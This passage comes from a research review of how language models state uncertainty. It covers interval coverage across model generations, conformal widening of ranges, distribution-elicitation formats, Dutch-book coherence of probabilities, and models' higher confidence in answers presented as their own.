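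Most attempts to improve GPT-4o mini's ranges failed. Averaging the endpoints of three ranges slightly lowered coverage for general knowledge and medicine. When the model was shown some of its earlier ranges and asked to propose a better one, coverage fell by 3 to 9 percentage points. Combining three ranges into one that spanned them all raised coverage by 8 to 16 points, but Bahaj and colleagues did not use a score that penalizes the extra width.

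By late 2026, the models in both studies are old. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 2024. The requested level does have some effect on the intervals that newer models give. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven models on 1,000 questions about numbers that appeared in the news between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the year's shortfall in the silver supply. The models were trained on data from before that period and could search an archive of earlier articles. Their 90% intervals contained the outcome from 62% (DeepSeek V3.2) to 79% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time.

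In a further test, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro widened their intervals as the requested confidence level rose from 80% to 95%, but not by enough, and their coverage fell further below the level requested. When Qin and Andriushchenko left the confidence level out of the prompt, coverage dropped from 75% to 68% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 67% for Claude Opus 4.6. The questions differed from those in the older studies, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone. But newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had higher coverage than older models from the same company on the same questions.

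The results were much worse when models had to estimate unfamiliar statistics. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about personality traits, health and jobs. They calculated the true answers from raw data, so the models were unlikely to have seen them. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 43%, but its 90% intervals contained 65% to 73% of the outcomes in Qin and Andriushchenko's news questions. So how overprecise a model appears depends heavily on what it has to estimate.

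The wording may have made this result look worse than it was. One prompt asked for the percentage of Germans who are "extremely high in Conscientiousness" and for "a 95% confidence interval". In survey research, that interval usually means the margin of error from sampling, which is tiny in a large survey. A model that interpreted it that way would give a very narrow range even if its estimate was uncertain. Asking for a range that contains the true value with 95% probability would be a fairer test. "Extremely high" also has no fixed meaning, so a model could be wrong about the threshold as well as about Germans, though a careful respondent would widen the range to allow for that.

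### Does more reasoning widen the range?

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which could make their ranges too narrow. Epstein and colleagues point out that a model could reason about a question in many ways, each leading to somewhat different answers. Once it has written down one line of reasoning, it gives probability mainly to the answers that follow from that line. On average, its distribution must then be narrower than the one that covers every line it might have taken. But a narrower distribution is a fault only if the reasoning does not also bring the model closer to the truth.

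Hobor and colleagues tested nine reasoning models at up to three levels of effort. Pooled across models, more effort made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but did not significantly change how often they contained the true value. Some of the comparisons are unreliable because the models did not answer the same questions at each level. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model failed to answer 89% of the questions because it used up its allowance first. Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 98% at every level, and its typical error stayed at 23% to 24%.

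Qin and Andriushchenko found more benefit when they gave models background information about each news question and asked for 90% intervals:

| Model | Coverage at low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 70% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | not available | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | 77% | 78% | 76% |

Claude Opus 4.5's interval score also improved, so its higher coverage did not come merely from wider ranges. The other changes are small enough that chance could explain them. The two studies may disagree because they asked different kinds of questions. Extra reasoning can help a model work out what a news report implies for a later figure, but it helps less when the model doesn't know a health statistic. An older result doesn't clearly match either study. In Bahaj and colleagues' experiments, asking for step-by-step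 reasoning raised GPT-4o mini's coverage on general knowledge from 68% to 80% but did not raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

### Ranges in the wrong place

A range can miss because it is too narrow or because its center is wrong, and these errors need different remedies. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) distinguished the two in tests of twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are among the newest that researchers have tested on intervals. The models received invented datasets, such as one on irrigation and soil erosion, and wrote code to estimate how much one thing affects another. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time, on both a realistic set of tasks and a deliberately hard one. In about three quarters of the misses, the interval was centered close to the truth but was too narrow.

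The models calculated these intervals from data rather than estimating them from memory or expectation. On the harder tasks, the data contained noisy measurements in place of the real quantities, and a standard formula that doesn't allow for that noise will give an interval that is too narrow. So the results show that very capable models still understate uncertainty in their work, but the results are weak evidence about how the same models would answer a FermiEval question.

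*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to forecast how specific changes to a machine-learning program would affect the program's results on 24 tasks. The model's 80% intervals contained 51% of the outcomes. When the model also received a card meant to explain the change, its intervals became 21% wider but contained only 49%. The model must have widened the wrong intervals or moved their centers, so width was not the only problem with its forecasts. Fewer than half of the cards had any content, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether good explanations help.

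The upper end of some ranges is also too high. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) asked 29 models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, for five quantiles of future values. In one experiment, the models saw the rising phase of simulated epidemics that public-health interventions later brought under control. More capable models gave worse forecasts (a correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy). When the numbers had grown in a straight line before similar falls, more capable models gave better forecasts (a correlation of 0.61).

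The stronger models detected the accelerating growth and raised their 90% quantiles, while barely changing their 10% quantiles. This widened their ranges, but toward values that never occurred. When forecasting late-1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could end the inflation, but still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high. Greater capability was even more strongly associated with worse forecasts among models with reasoning turned on, at least in a simulated strategy game.

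The strategy game also shows how an effect of the scoring method can look like an effect of question format. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the game, such as whether a treasury would exceed an earlier level, but worse on questions that asked for quantiles of the same quantities far in the future. When Merrill and colleagues turned the quantiles into yes-or-no forecasts and scored those, the more capable models again did better. The difference came from the scoring, because a yes-or-no score checks the distribution at a single value and ignores how far the top of the range extends.

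### Widening ranges with known answers

If a model's errors are regular enough, an analyst can correct its ranges without knowing their cause. Conformal adjustment does this with a set of similar questions whose answers are known. In Epstein and colleagues' version:

1. The model gives an interval for each question with a known answer.
2. The analyst measures how far each answer lies outside its interval. If the answer lies inside, the distance to the nearer end counts as a negative number.
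3. The analyst sorts these distances from smallest to largest. For a 90% interval and n questions, the analyst picks the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. The analyst moves both ends of every new interval outward by that distance, or inward if it is negative.

With 19 known answers, the position is 18. If the 18th distance is two powers of ten, a new range of 10³ to 10⁵ becomes 10¹ to 10⁷. The method works because a new question, ranked with the 19 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions, so its distance has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 18th.

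On the FermiEval test questions, this adjustment brought the coverage of all three main models close to the requested levels. It also reduced the average interval score by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. The quality of a model's original intervals still matters, because better ones need less widening and so remain more informative.

Adding the same distance to every interval ignores any information in the original widths about which questions are hard. Hobor and colleagues instead multiplied each interval's width, so the widest intervals grew the most. Coverage again came close to 95% in most cases. They describe the intervals as needing to be 2 to 5 times as wide, but their formula puts each end of the new interval 2 to 5 original widths from the estimate, so the adjusted intervals were 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals.

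They also recommend at least 15 known answers for each model and subject, which is too few for a 95% interval because the method would use the 16th-smallest miss, and 15 answers give only 15 misses. The guarantee needs at least 19 answers at the 95% level and 99 at the 99% level. Near those minimums, the largest miss alone determines the adjustment.

The guarantee also assumes that the new questions are so similar to the old ones that someone shown all of them in random order could not tell which were new. Distances learned from quiet measles seasons would not guarantee coverage for a forecast of an unusual outbreak. Even when the assumption holds, the guaranteed coverage is an average over all the questions. In Qin and Andriushchenko's data, most models' intervals contained more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but fewer than 65% of answers above 100,000. A single adjustment could bring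 the average to 90% while leaving ranges for large numbers too narrow and ranges for small numbers too wide.

### How far does the likeness to people go?

Like people, every model in these studies gave ranges that contained the truth less often than requested at the high confidence levels researchers usually ask for. The older models also ignored the requested probability, much as Jørgensen's software developers did, and newer models adjust their ranges for it too little. Models, like people, often give wider ranges for quantities they have less information about.

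In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, expertise hardly raised how often people's intervals contained the truth. Greater ability seems to help models more. In Hobor and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the truth about 43% of the time, compared with only 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The two comparisons are not quite the same, though, because a larger model differs from a smaller one in more than subject knowledge.

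It is unclear whether narrow ranges have similar causes in people and models. The perception tunnel resembles the naive sampling model of human judgment, since in both the respondent treats a small part of the possibilities as the whole, but GPT-4o mini's results at the 60% level count against the perception tunnel. Models might also have learned from human writing, or from people who rated their answers, that a narrow range sounds more helpful, but none of these experiments tested that explanation.

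The evidence that models judge given ranges better than they produce them is also only suggestive. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told eleven models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers fixed the width of the range, as in interval evaluation, but each model chose the center. They calculated the correct probabilities from official US life tables.

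Five reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave an average probability of 53.5%, when the correct average was 54.2%. Six chat models were overconfident, giving an average of 66.5% when the correct average was 52.8%. The reasoning models' result is far better than any result described here for ranges that models produced, but life expectancy is well documented, and the study did not ask the same models to produce ranges for it. The averages also combine errors in opposite directions. When the guess had to be within one year, the eleven models on average gave it a 34% chance of being right, but the true chance was about 10%. On the easiest questions, they tended to be underconfident.

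## Does asking a model for several probabilities at once improve them?

SPIES has people describe a whole distribution, which usually raises the coverage of their intervals. Language models can also do this in one reply. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe distributions with mathematical curves instead of bins. For each question, the model chose a bell curve, a log-normal curve (a skewed shape that suits prices and other positive quantities) or a beta curve (for proportions), and described its center and spread.

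The 178 questions asked for statistics such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and take medication for depression. The researchers calculated 43 of the answers from job listings, 61 from company finances and 74 from a national health survey. They combined up to three conditions at random in each question, so few of the answers are likely to have appeared in the models' training data.

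To judge the distributions, Renda and colleagues compared them with estimates from a few real records. For the question about weight, they drew five people at random from the group and calculated a distribution from those five alone. They concluded that the models' distributions were about as good as those calculated from five records, but the results for o4-mini, one of the best of the six models, varied widely by subject. In the last column, a ratio above 1 means the model's distribution had a worse continuous ranked probability score than the one from five records.

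| Subject | Model's estimate closer than one from 5 records | Closer than one from 30 records | Score relative to 5 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job listings | 37% | 9% | 2.4 |
| Company finances | 51% | 51% | 1.0 |
| Health | 74% | 38% | 1.2 |

On health questions, the model's central estimate usually beat one based on five records, but its distribution scored slightly worse on average because a few large misses outweighed its frequent small wins. On company finances, estimates based on 30 records did no better against the model than those based on five, probably because a few huge companies can dominate an average.

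The distributions were still useful when combined with data. Adding o4-mini's distribution to five records gave a closer estimate than the records alone on about 70% of questions in all three subjects.

The models were overconfident about companies and health, and underconfident about jobs. For company finances, even the best models' distributions had to extend three standard deviations either side of the mean to contain 80% of the true values, compared with 1.3 for a calibrated bell curve. The models also tended to overestimate, since more than a quarter of the true values fell in the lowest quarter of their distributions.

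### Three ways to describe the same curve

Renda and colleagues tested whether the way a model describes its distribution matters. They put the questions to o4-mini and GPT-4o in three formats:

- **Direct:** the model gives the parameters that define the curve.
- **Quantiles:** the model gives the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles.
- **Mean and spread:** the model gives a best guess and a standard deviation.

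The researchers compared the error of the central estimate, calibration, overall score and the width of the distributions. They concluded that the format had no consequential effect on performance, and neither did the instructions about the model's role, the randomness of its output or the amount of reasoning. They show each format's accuracy and calibration only on a chart, as changes from the direct format, so the text gives no figures for ranking the three formats.

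A modest effect on calibration would have been hard to detect. The calibration measure takes the share of true values that fall in each quarter of the models' distributions and adds up how far each share is from 25%. The ideal score is zero, but with so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would score about 0.21 on the job listings and 0.16 on the health questions by chance. Using the same questions for every format removes only some of this noise.

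Each format also allows its own mistakes. In the direct format, the model must give the parameters of a log-normal curve as logarithms. The prompt warns that entering 30 to mean $30 would produce a median of about $10 trillion. o4-mini and GPT-4o apparently made this conversion correctly, since the direct format did about as well as the others.

The quantile format avoids logarithms but requires the analyst to fit a curve. One example in the prompt, described as a normal distribution, gives a city's average summer temperature as 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30°C at the five quantiles. The middle three values imply a standard deviation of 3.0°C, but the outer two imply 2.4°C. No normal distribution fits all five values exactly, so the width of the final distribution depends partly on how the analyst chooses to fit the curve.

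The three formats may also have produced similar results because they have much in common. In all three, the model was told to choose a type of curve and reason about its uncertainty before answering, and the model supplied the values. In experiments on people, the large differences appeared between supplying values for given probabilities and supplying probabilities for given values, a comparison that OPENESTIMATE did not test.

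### Betting against a model's probabilities

A model that answers related questions separately may give probabilities that contradict each other. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured such contradictions by the profit a bettor could guarantee from them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

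In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range and 0.3833 that it would fall in the next. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 for the two ranges combined. Suppose each probability is the price in dollars of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens:

1. The bettor buys a ticket on each of the two ranges, for 78.33 cents in total.
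2. The bettor sells someone else a ticket on the combined range for 81.67 cents.
3. If the return falls in either range, the bettor collects $1 and pays out $1. If it falls elsewhere, no ticket pays.

The bettor keeps 3.34 cents either way. Andrews and Sarkar divide this by the three dollars at stake, which gives a profit of 0.0111 per dollar. In general, they look for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit:

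profit = the maximum over bets b of the minimum over outcomes of Σ bᵢ × (xᵢ − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, xᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and the sizes of the bets add up to at most 1. A negative bet means selling a ticket.

More simply, the same number is the smallest correction that would make the probabilities coherent, measured by the largest change to any one of them. In the example, raising each of the two smaller probabilities by 1.11 percentage points and lowering the larger one by the same amount would remove the contradiction.

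For the main experiment, Andrews and Sarkar chose 100 pairs of a stock and a day. They showed the model the stock's previous 60 daily returns and divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges. The 14 questions covered every combination of one, two or three of these ranges. The model answered each question in a separate session.

Across 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. These profits correspond to average corrections of at most 0.2 percentage points to GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities and at most 20 points to Mistral's.

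When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one query, the profit fell almost to zero, about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its opposite also reduced the profit. But pairing events with little logical connection increased it, so the improvement did not come simply from asking more questions at once. A model that sees all the events can choose probabilities for the four ranges and add them up to answer the other questions.

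Andrews and Sarkar tested the grouped query only on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of the 15 models, so the contradictions that grouping removed were very small to begin with. Grouping might help a model like Mistral Small much more, or such a model might still give contradictory answers.

Averaging five replies to the same question helped only a little, because 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical all five times. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the answers less coherent, and some remarks increased the profit about tenfold.

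#### Why separate answers disagree

The stock example is unusual in one respect, because the combined range received more than the sum of its parts. People usually err the other way, as with partition dependence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found the human pattern in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models. They asked about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and checked whether the answers obeyed rules such as

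P(A) + P(B but not A) = P(A or B)

The left side tended to exceed the right. The larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that a model, like a person, combines a small sample of evidence with a prior that pulls every answer toward 50%. If the sample has N cases and β is the strength of the prior, the average answer for an event with underlying probability θ is

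(N × θ + β) / (N + 2β)

With N = 8 and β = 1, this equals 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the two parts have underlying probabilities of 30% and 20%, so the whole has 50%. The model will report 34% and 26% for the parts, which total 60%, but still 50% for the whole. The total for the parts is too high because each answer is separately pulled toward 50%. The models' answers fitted this account, but a simpler explanation based on random noise fitted them about equally well.

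#### Newer models and joint questions

Jhang (2026) tested newer models in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. One item described Tomasz, who hikes every weekend and keeps a notebook of the birds he sees. A model then judged statements such as "Tomasz drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club", which can't be more likely than that he drives a truck.

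Asking GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about all the related statements in one query lowered the probability they gave the combined statement by 2.3 to 3.4 points relative to the single one. This change was in the right direction, because a combined statement cannot be more probable than a single statement it contains. But Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini at its higher reasoning effort, already gave the combined statement a lower probability on average when asked about each statement separately, so a larger difference was not necessarily an improvement for them.

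### Does coherence make forecasts more accurate?

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster can be perfectly coherent without being accurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Among their 15 models, though, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and the models ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The correlation could arise because stronger models are both more coherent and more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar report Brier scores only for the separate questions, so their results do not show whether asking all 14 together improved accuracy.

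Removing a contradiction can always help in principle, because for any incoherent set of probabilities there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever happens. But the guaranteed gain can be tiny. Changing the three probabilities in the stock example by 1.11 percentage points each improves their average Brier score by 0.0111², or about 0.0001. The gain grows with the square of the correction, so it is larger for a very incoherent model. A model that answers all the questions in one query may also give a different coherent set, which could be further from the truth than its original answers.

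Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether forecasts from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet obeyed ten rules of probability. The more consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores. The researchers then built a system that generated questions related to the original one and adjusted the forecasts until they agreed. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the system used, but not on other rules, and did not make them more accurate.

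Jhang's study includes a direct comparison of accuracy. Four models, answering without extended reasoning, gave probabilities for three options, exactly one of which had to be true. The correct probabilities were known. Each model gave several weighted estimates for each option. Jhang averaged these, then rescaled the three results to total 100%.

| How the model answered | Average error after rescaling | Favored the right option |
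|---|---|---|
| All three together, with a required total of 100% | 8.7 points | 78% |
| All three together, with no required total | 7.4 points | 82% |
| Each option in a separate query | 7.0 points | 80% |

Asking about the options together worked no better than asking about each one separately and rescaling the answers. Errors were largest when the model had to make the total 100% itself, and the difference from both alternatives was statistically significant. The differences in the last column could be due to chance.

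This may be a problem for using SPIES with models, because SPIES accepts only answers that total 100%. An analyst could instead let the model answer freely and then rescale its probabilities to total 100%. However, the models here had to keep several estimates per option consistent, which is harder than giving one probability per bin, and each model saw only 16 groups of problems.

### Five guesses at one probability

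Averaging several of a person's estimates usually reduces their error, which makes it tempting to ask a model for several estimates too. In Jhang's main format, the model gives five estimates of the same probability and a weight for each, with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted average is the final answer. For the statement that Tomasz is a truck driver in a birdwatching club, GPT-6.1 Sol answered:

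| Estimate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The weighted average is 1.925%. Asked for a single answer in another session, the model said 2%.

The five guesses resemble the bins in SPIES, but each bin is a different possible outcome, while the guesses are all estimates of the same probability. The statement is either true or false, so an answer of 1.925% already describes the whole distribution. The other four guesses may indicate how firm the model's estimate is, but they would not change the fair price of a bet.

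The five guesses are also less independent than estimates a person makes weeks apart, because the model writes them all in one reply, where earlier guesses can affect later ones.

#### Where the format helped and where it did not

Jhang tested the format on problems with exact answers, using the same four models as for the three options. In some problems, the model had to update a probability from evidence. In others, it had to combine the rates of two groups, worded as either successes or failures. The last column shows how far the answers shifted between those two wordings.

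| Format | Error in updating | Error in combining rates | Shift between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5.1 points | 7.9 points | 9.2 points |
| Brief arithmetic, then one answer | 0.8 points | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Five guesses without weights | 7.8 points | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Five guesses with weights | 10.5 points | 2.1 points | 4.0 points |

Asking for five weighted guesses doubled the updating errors compared with asking for a single answer. It reduced the errors in combining rates, but the average gain disappears without one model, Gemma 4 26B. Asking for brief arithmetic before a single answer worked better on every measure than asking for either kind of multiple guess.

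Much of the worsening came from asking for weights, which raised the three measures by 2 to 4 points compared with asking for five unweighted guesses. When Jhang ignored the weights in those replies, the results changed by less than 0.1 points. The guesses themselves were worse when the model also had to weight them, so averaging them differently would not fix the problem.

These problems involve no real uncertainty, so there is no reason for a model that can do the arithmetic to give five answers. The results are therefore weak evidence about forecasts, where several estimates could reflect different possible futures.

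In other tests, the effect depended on the model. Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked for its probability, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five weighted guesses increased GPT-OSS-120B's error by 10.7 points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2. The format can increase error here because no guess can exceed 100%, so any spread among the guesses pulls their average down. In tests with irrelevant anchors, the format made Qwen3-8B much less sensitive to the anchor and GPT-OSS-120B more so.

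#### Fewer extreme answers, weaker reactions

A companion study, *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026), tested how models respond to new information. Jhang gave each of 15 model configurations a description of a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was, before and after adding information that made the statement more or less likely. Jhang measured how often answers were extreme (at most 5% or at least 95%) and how far they moved in the right direction.

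| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five weighted | Movement, one estimate | Movement, five weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25% | 14% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 4% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 42% | 5% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |

The five-guess format reduced extreme answers in all 15 configurations, but it also weakened the response to evidence in nearly all of them. For Qwen3-8B, the share of strengthening sentences that moved the answer the wrong way rose from 14% to 34%. The scenes have no known probabilities, so the data cannot show whether the less extreme answers were better calibrated or whether the original movements were too large.

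Using only the guess with the highest weight, instead of the average of the guesses, reduced Qwen3-8B's loss of movement from 7.9 to 4.6 points and turned GPT-OSS-120B's loss of 2.3 points into a gain of 1.7.

Asking for weights seemed to do harm here too. In an exploratory test of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, five unweighted guesses moved almost 90% as much as a single estimate, while five weighted guesses moved about 60% as much. But the unweighted guesses were much closer together, so they showed less about any alternatives the model might have considered.

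### Letting a formula set the width

Another approach gives the model less to say about uncertainty. LEAP, a forecasting method that Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, introduced, never asks the model for a range. To forecast a number:

1. The analyst sets a starting distribution, from past data where possible and otherwise from the model's background knowledge.
2. The model reads one piece of evidence at a time and gives the value that the evidence suggests, with labels for features such as its source and reliability.
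3. A fixed table converts the labels into a standard deviation. A report of the target itself starts at 8% of the quantity's scale, and an indirect signal at 18%.
4. A formula combines the starting distribution with all the evidence, and the program reads the quantiles from the result.

Suppose the starting distribution has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and one report gives an estimate of 110 with a standard deviation of 5. The formula weights each value by one divided by the square of its standard deviation, so the report counts four times as much as the starting estimate. The combined mean is 108 and the standard deviation is about 4.5, which gives an 80% interval of roughly 102 to 114.

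Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a model that read all the evidence at once and gave a number with a range around it. LEAP scored better with all five models on a version of the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. The improvement was smallest for DeepSeek V3.2 (0.259 to 0.258) and largest for GPT-5.4 mini (0.541 to 0.020). The largest gain may come partly from preventing gross errors, such as confused units. When LEAP has a starting distribution based on data, it discards any suggested value more than four standard deviations from the mean.

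The comparison does not isolate the effect of the question format, because LEAP also separates the evidence, adds a starting distribution and uses many more queries. In further tests on 60 questions, LEAP kept its advantage when the other method had the same starting distribution and a similar amount of computing. But those tests combined numerical and multiple-choice questions, with no separate score for the numerical forecasts. Only 52 of the full benchmark's 347 questions asked for a number.

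None of these studies asks a model to spread probability over bins, as in SPIES, and compares the resulting interval with one the model states directly. They also don't compare a model's judgments of fixed ranges with the ranges it produces. OPENESTIMATE's questions would suit both tests because the true values are known but mostly unpublished. The researcher would have to choose the bins and ranges without using those values, since otherwise the question would give the model a hint.

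## Does a model's confidence depend on whose answer it judges and how the confidence is read?

The closest researchers have come to comparing the ranges language models produce with the ranges they are given is an experiment with single answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a question and an answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one version the answer appeared in the model's turn of the chat, as if the model had just given it, and in the other it appeared in the user's turn.

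The researchers tested six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured confidence in three ways. The model gave a percentage, chose one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", or judged whether the answer was true, with the probability of the token "true" taken as its confidence. Most of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The table shows how many percentage points more confident the models were when the answer appeared to be their own.

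| Questions | Token probability of "true" | Percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four options | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| MMLU, no options shown | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 19 | 10 | 14 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| MMLU, four options, GPT-5.2 only | 8 | 11 | 22 |

The effect varied greatly between models. On MMLU, it was 1.5 points when Llama 3.1 70B gave percentages and 46 points when Qwen3 30B used phrases. The direction of the effect is surprising because chat models tend to agree with users, which should have made them more confident in the user's answers.

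The researchers in the MMLU experiment supplied the answers that were presented as the models' own. They presented all four options one at a time, so three of every four answers attributed to a model were wrong. The extra confidence therefore came from how the answer was presented, not from any thinking that had produced it. The prompts also differed slightly in wording, since one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", so the turn in which the answer appeared may not account for the whole effect.

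Kim and Kang found a smaller preference that does not depend on a label. They inserted answers from various sources into the model's turn without saying who wrote them. On questions the model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as it gave the correct answer. When a trivia answer had two accepted spellings, the model gave the standard one 15 points more confidence than the alternative.

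Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend moving a model's answer into the user's turn before asking for its confidence. On MMLU, this reduced the average calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence) from 61 to 43 points for percentages and from 50 to 24 for phrases. But only a quarter of the options were correct, so almost any change that lowered confidence would have reduced this error. Giving every option 25% would result in no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better). With the answer in the user's turn, the models' average Brier score was worse than that for percentages, at 0.35, and slightly better for phrases, at 0.18.

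### A loose parallel with people

These results resemble Hansson and colleagues' finding that students were more overconfident about ranges they had produced than other students were about the same ranges. But in that study one group produced ranges and the other evaluated them, while the models always judged a given answer. Teigen and Jørgensen's participants often doubted their own ranges when asked to judge them, so the human effect seems to depend more on the task than on whose range it is.

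The explanations for the human effect are also hard to apply to multiple-choice answers. A person's range can be too narrow because they recalled only a few cases or wanted to be informative, but a multiple-choice answer has no width. A researcher could make a closer comparison by having a model produce ranges and then asking it for the probability that each contains the true value, presenting the range as the model's own in some sessions and as the user's in others.

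Michael and colleagues also gave models answers and told them the answers were their own. Only 52% of the answers were correct, but the eleven models gave them an average probability of 69%, ranging from 54% for o3 to 96% for Claude Sonnet 4. No version attributed the answers to someone else, so it is unclear how much the claim of ownership contributed to this overconfidence.

The study had no human participants, so its comparison with people relies on earlier research. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and the models showed the same pattern when guessing age at death. On the easiest version, they put the probability of being within 20 years at 80.5% on average, but the correct figure was 92%. Random error in confidence could produce this pattern in both people and models, because it would make confidence change less with difficulty than accuracy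 does.

### The same answer after different prompts

Token probabilities may look like a more direct measure of confidence, but they depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang measured this by keeping the answer fixed:

1. A model received a question with a request for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct.
2. The researchers recorded the guess, the stated probability and whether the guess was right.
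3. They placed the same guess after several different prompts and calculated its token probability each time, averaging over the tokens so that long answers were not at a disadvantage.

The study tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations of model and question set. The last column below shows how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher token probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%, and using the models' stated probabilities instead gave 70%.

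| Text before the answer | Average token probability | Right answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 15% | 57% |
| Question and an instruction to give only a short guess | 56% | 72% |
| Original request for a guess and its probability | 73% | 76% |

Stated confidence appeared better than the other measure at separating right answers from wrong ones when the question was used alone, but worse when the original request was used. With the question alone, the calibration errors of the two measures differed by an average of 30 points, and switching to the original request changed that difference by an average of 29 points. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch clearly reversed which measure was better calibrated.

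Asking for a probability barely affected how well token probabilities ranked the answers. Most of the improvement came from the instruction to give only a short guess. This instruction likely helped because a model may answer a plain question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer receives a low probability even if the model has the fact right. When every prompt asked the models to choose a lettered option, changing the prompt moved the difference in calibration error by only 7 points on average, or 3 points without Qwen3.5-9B.

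The model's answer also scores well under the original request because the model chose it there by taking the most probable token at each step. Kim and Kang conclude that no prompt is neutral and that researchers should report the full text of their prompts.

The experiment covers short answers in English, given without any reasoning beforehand. The effect was at least as large in four bigger open models, including one with 72 billion parameters, but Kim and Kang did not test closed models.

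Token probabilities can be harder to interpret when a model reasons before answering. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, small models' stated confidence was well above their token probabilities, but Michael and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama models. These models had reasoned before answering, so a sentence such as "the answer should be C" could make the final "C" almost certain. The token probability then partly measured whether the model would repeat the answer it had already given.

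### "Might", "I don't know" and a score out of five

The way a model expresses uncertainty can matter even when logic determines how certain it should be. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on short stories about hidden objects. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the story rules out only the white one, so nobody can know whether the pencil is in the blue box. In other stories, the clues leave only one possibility.

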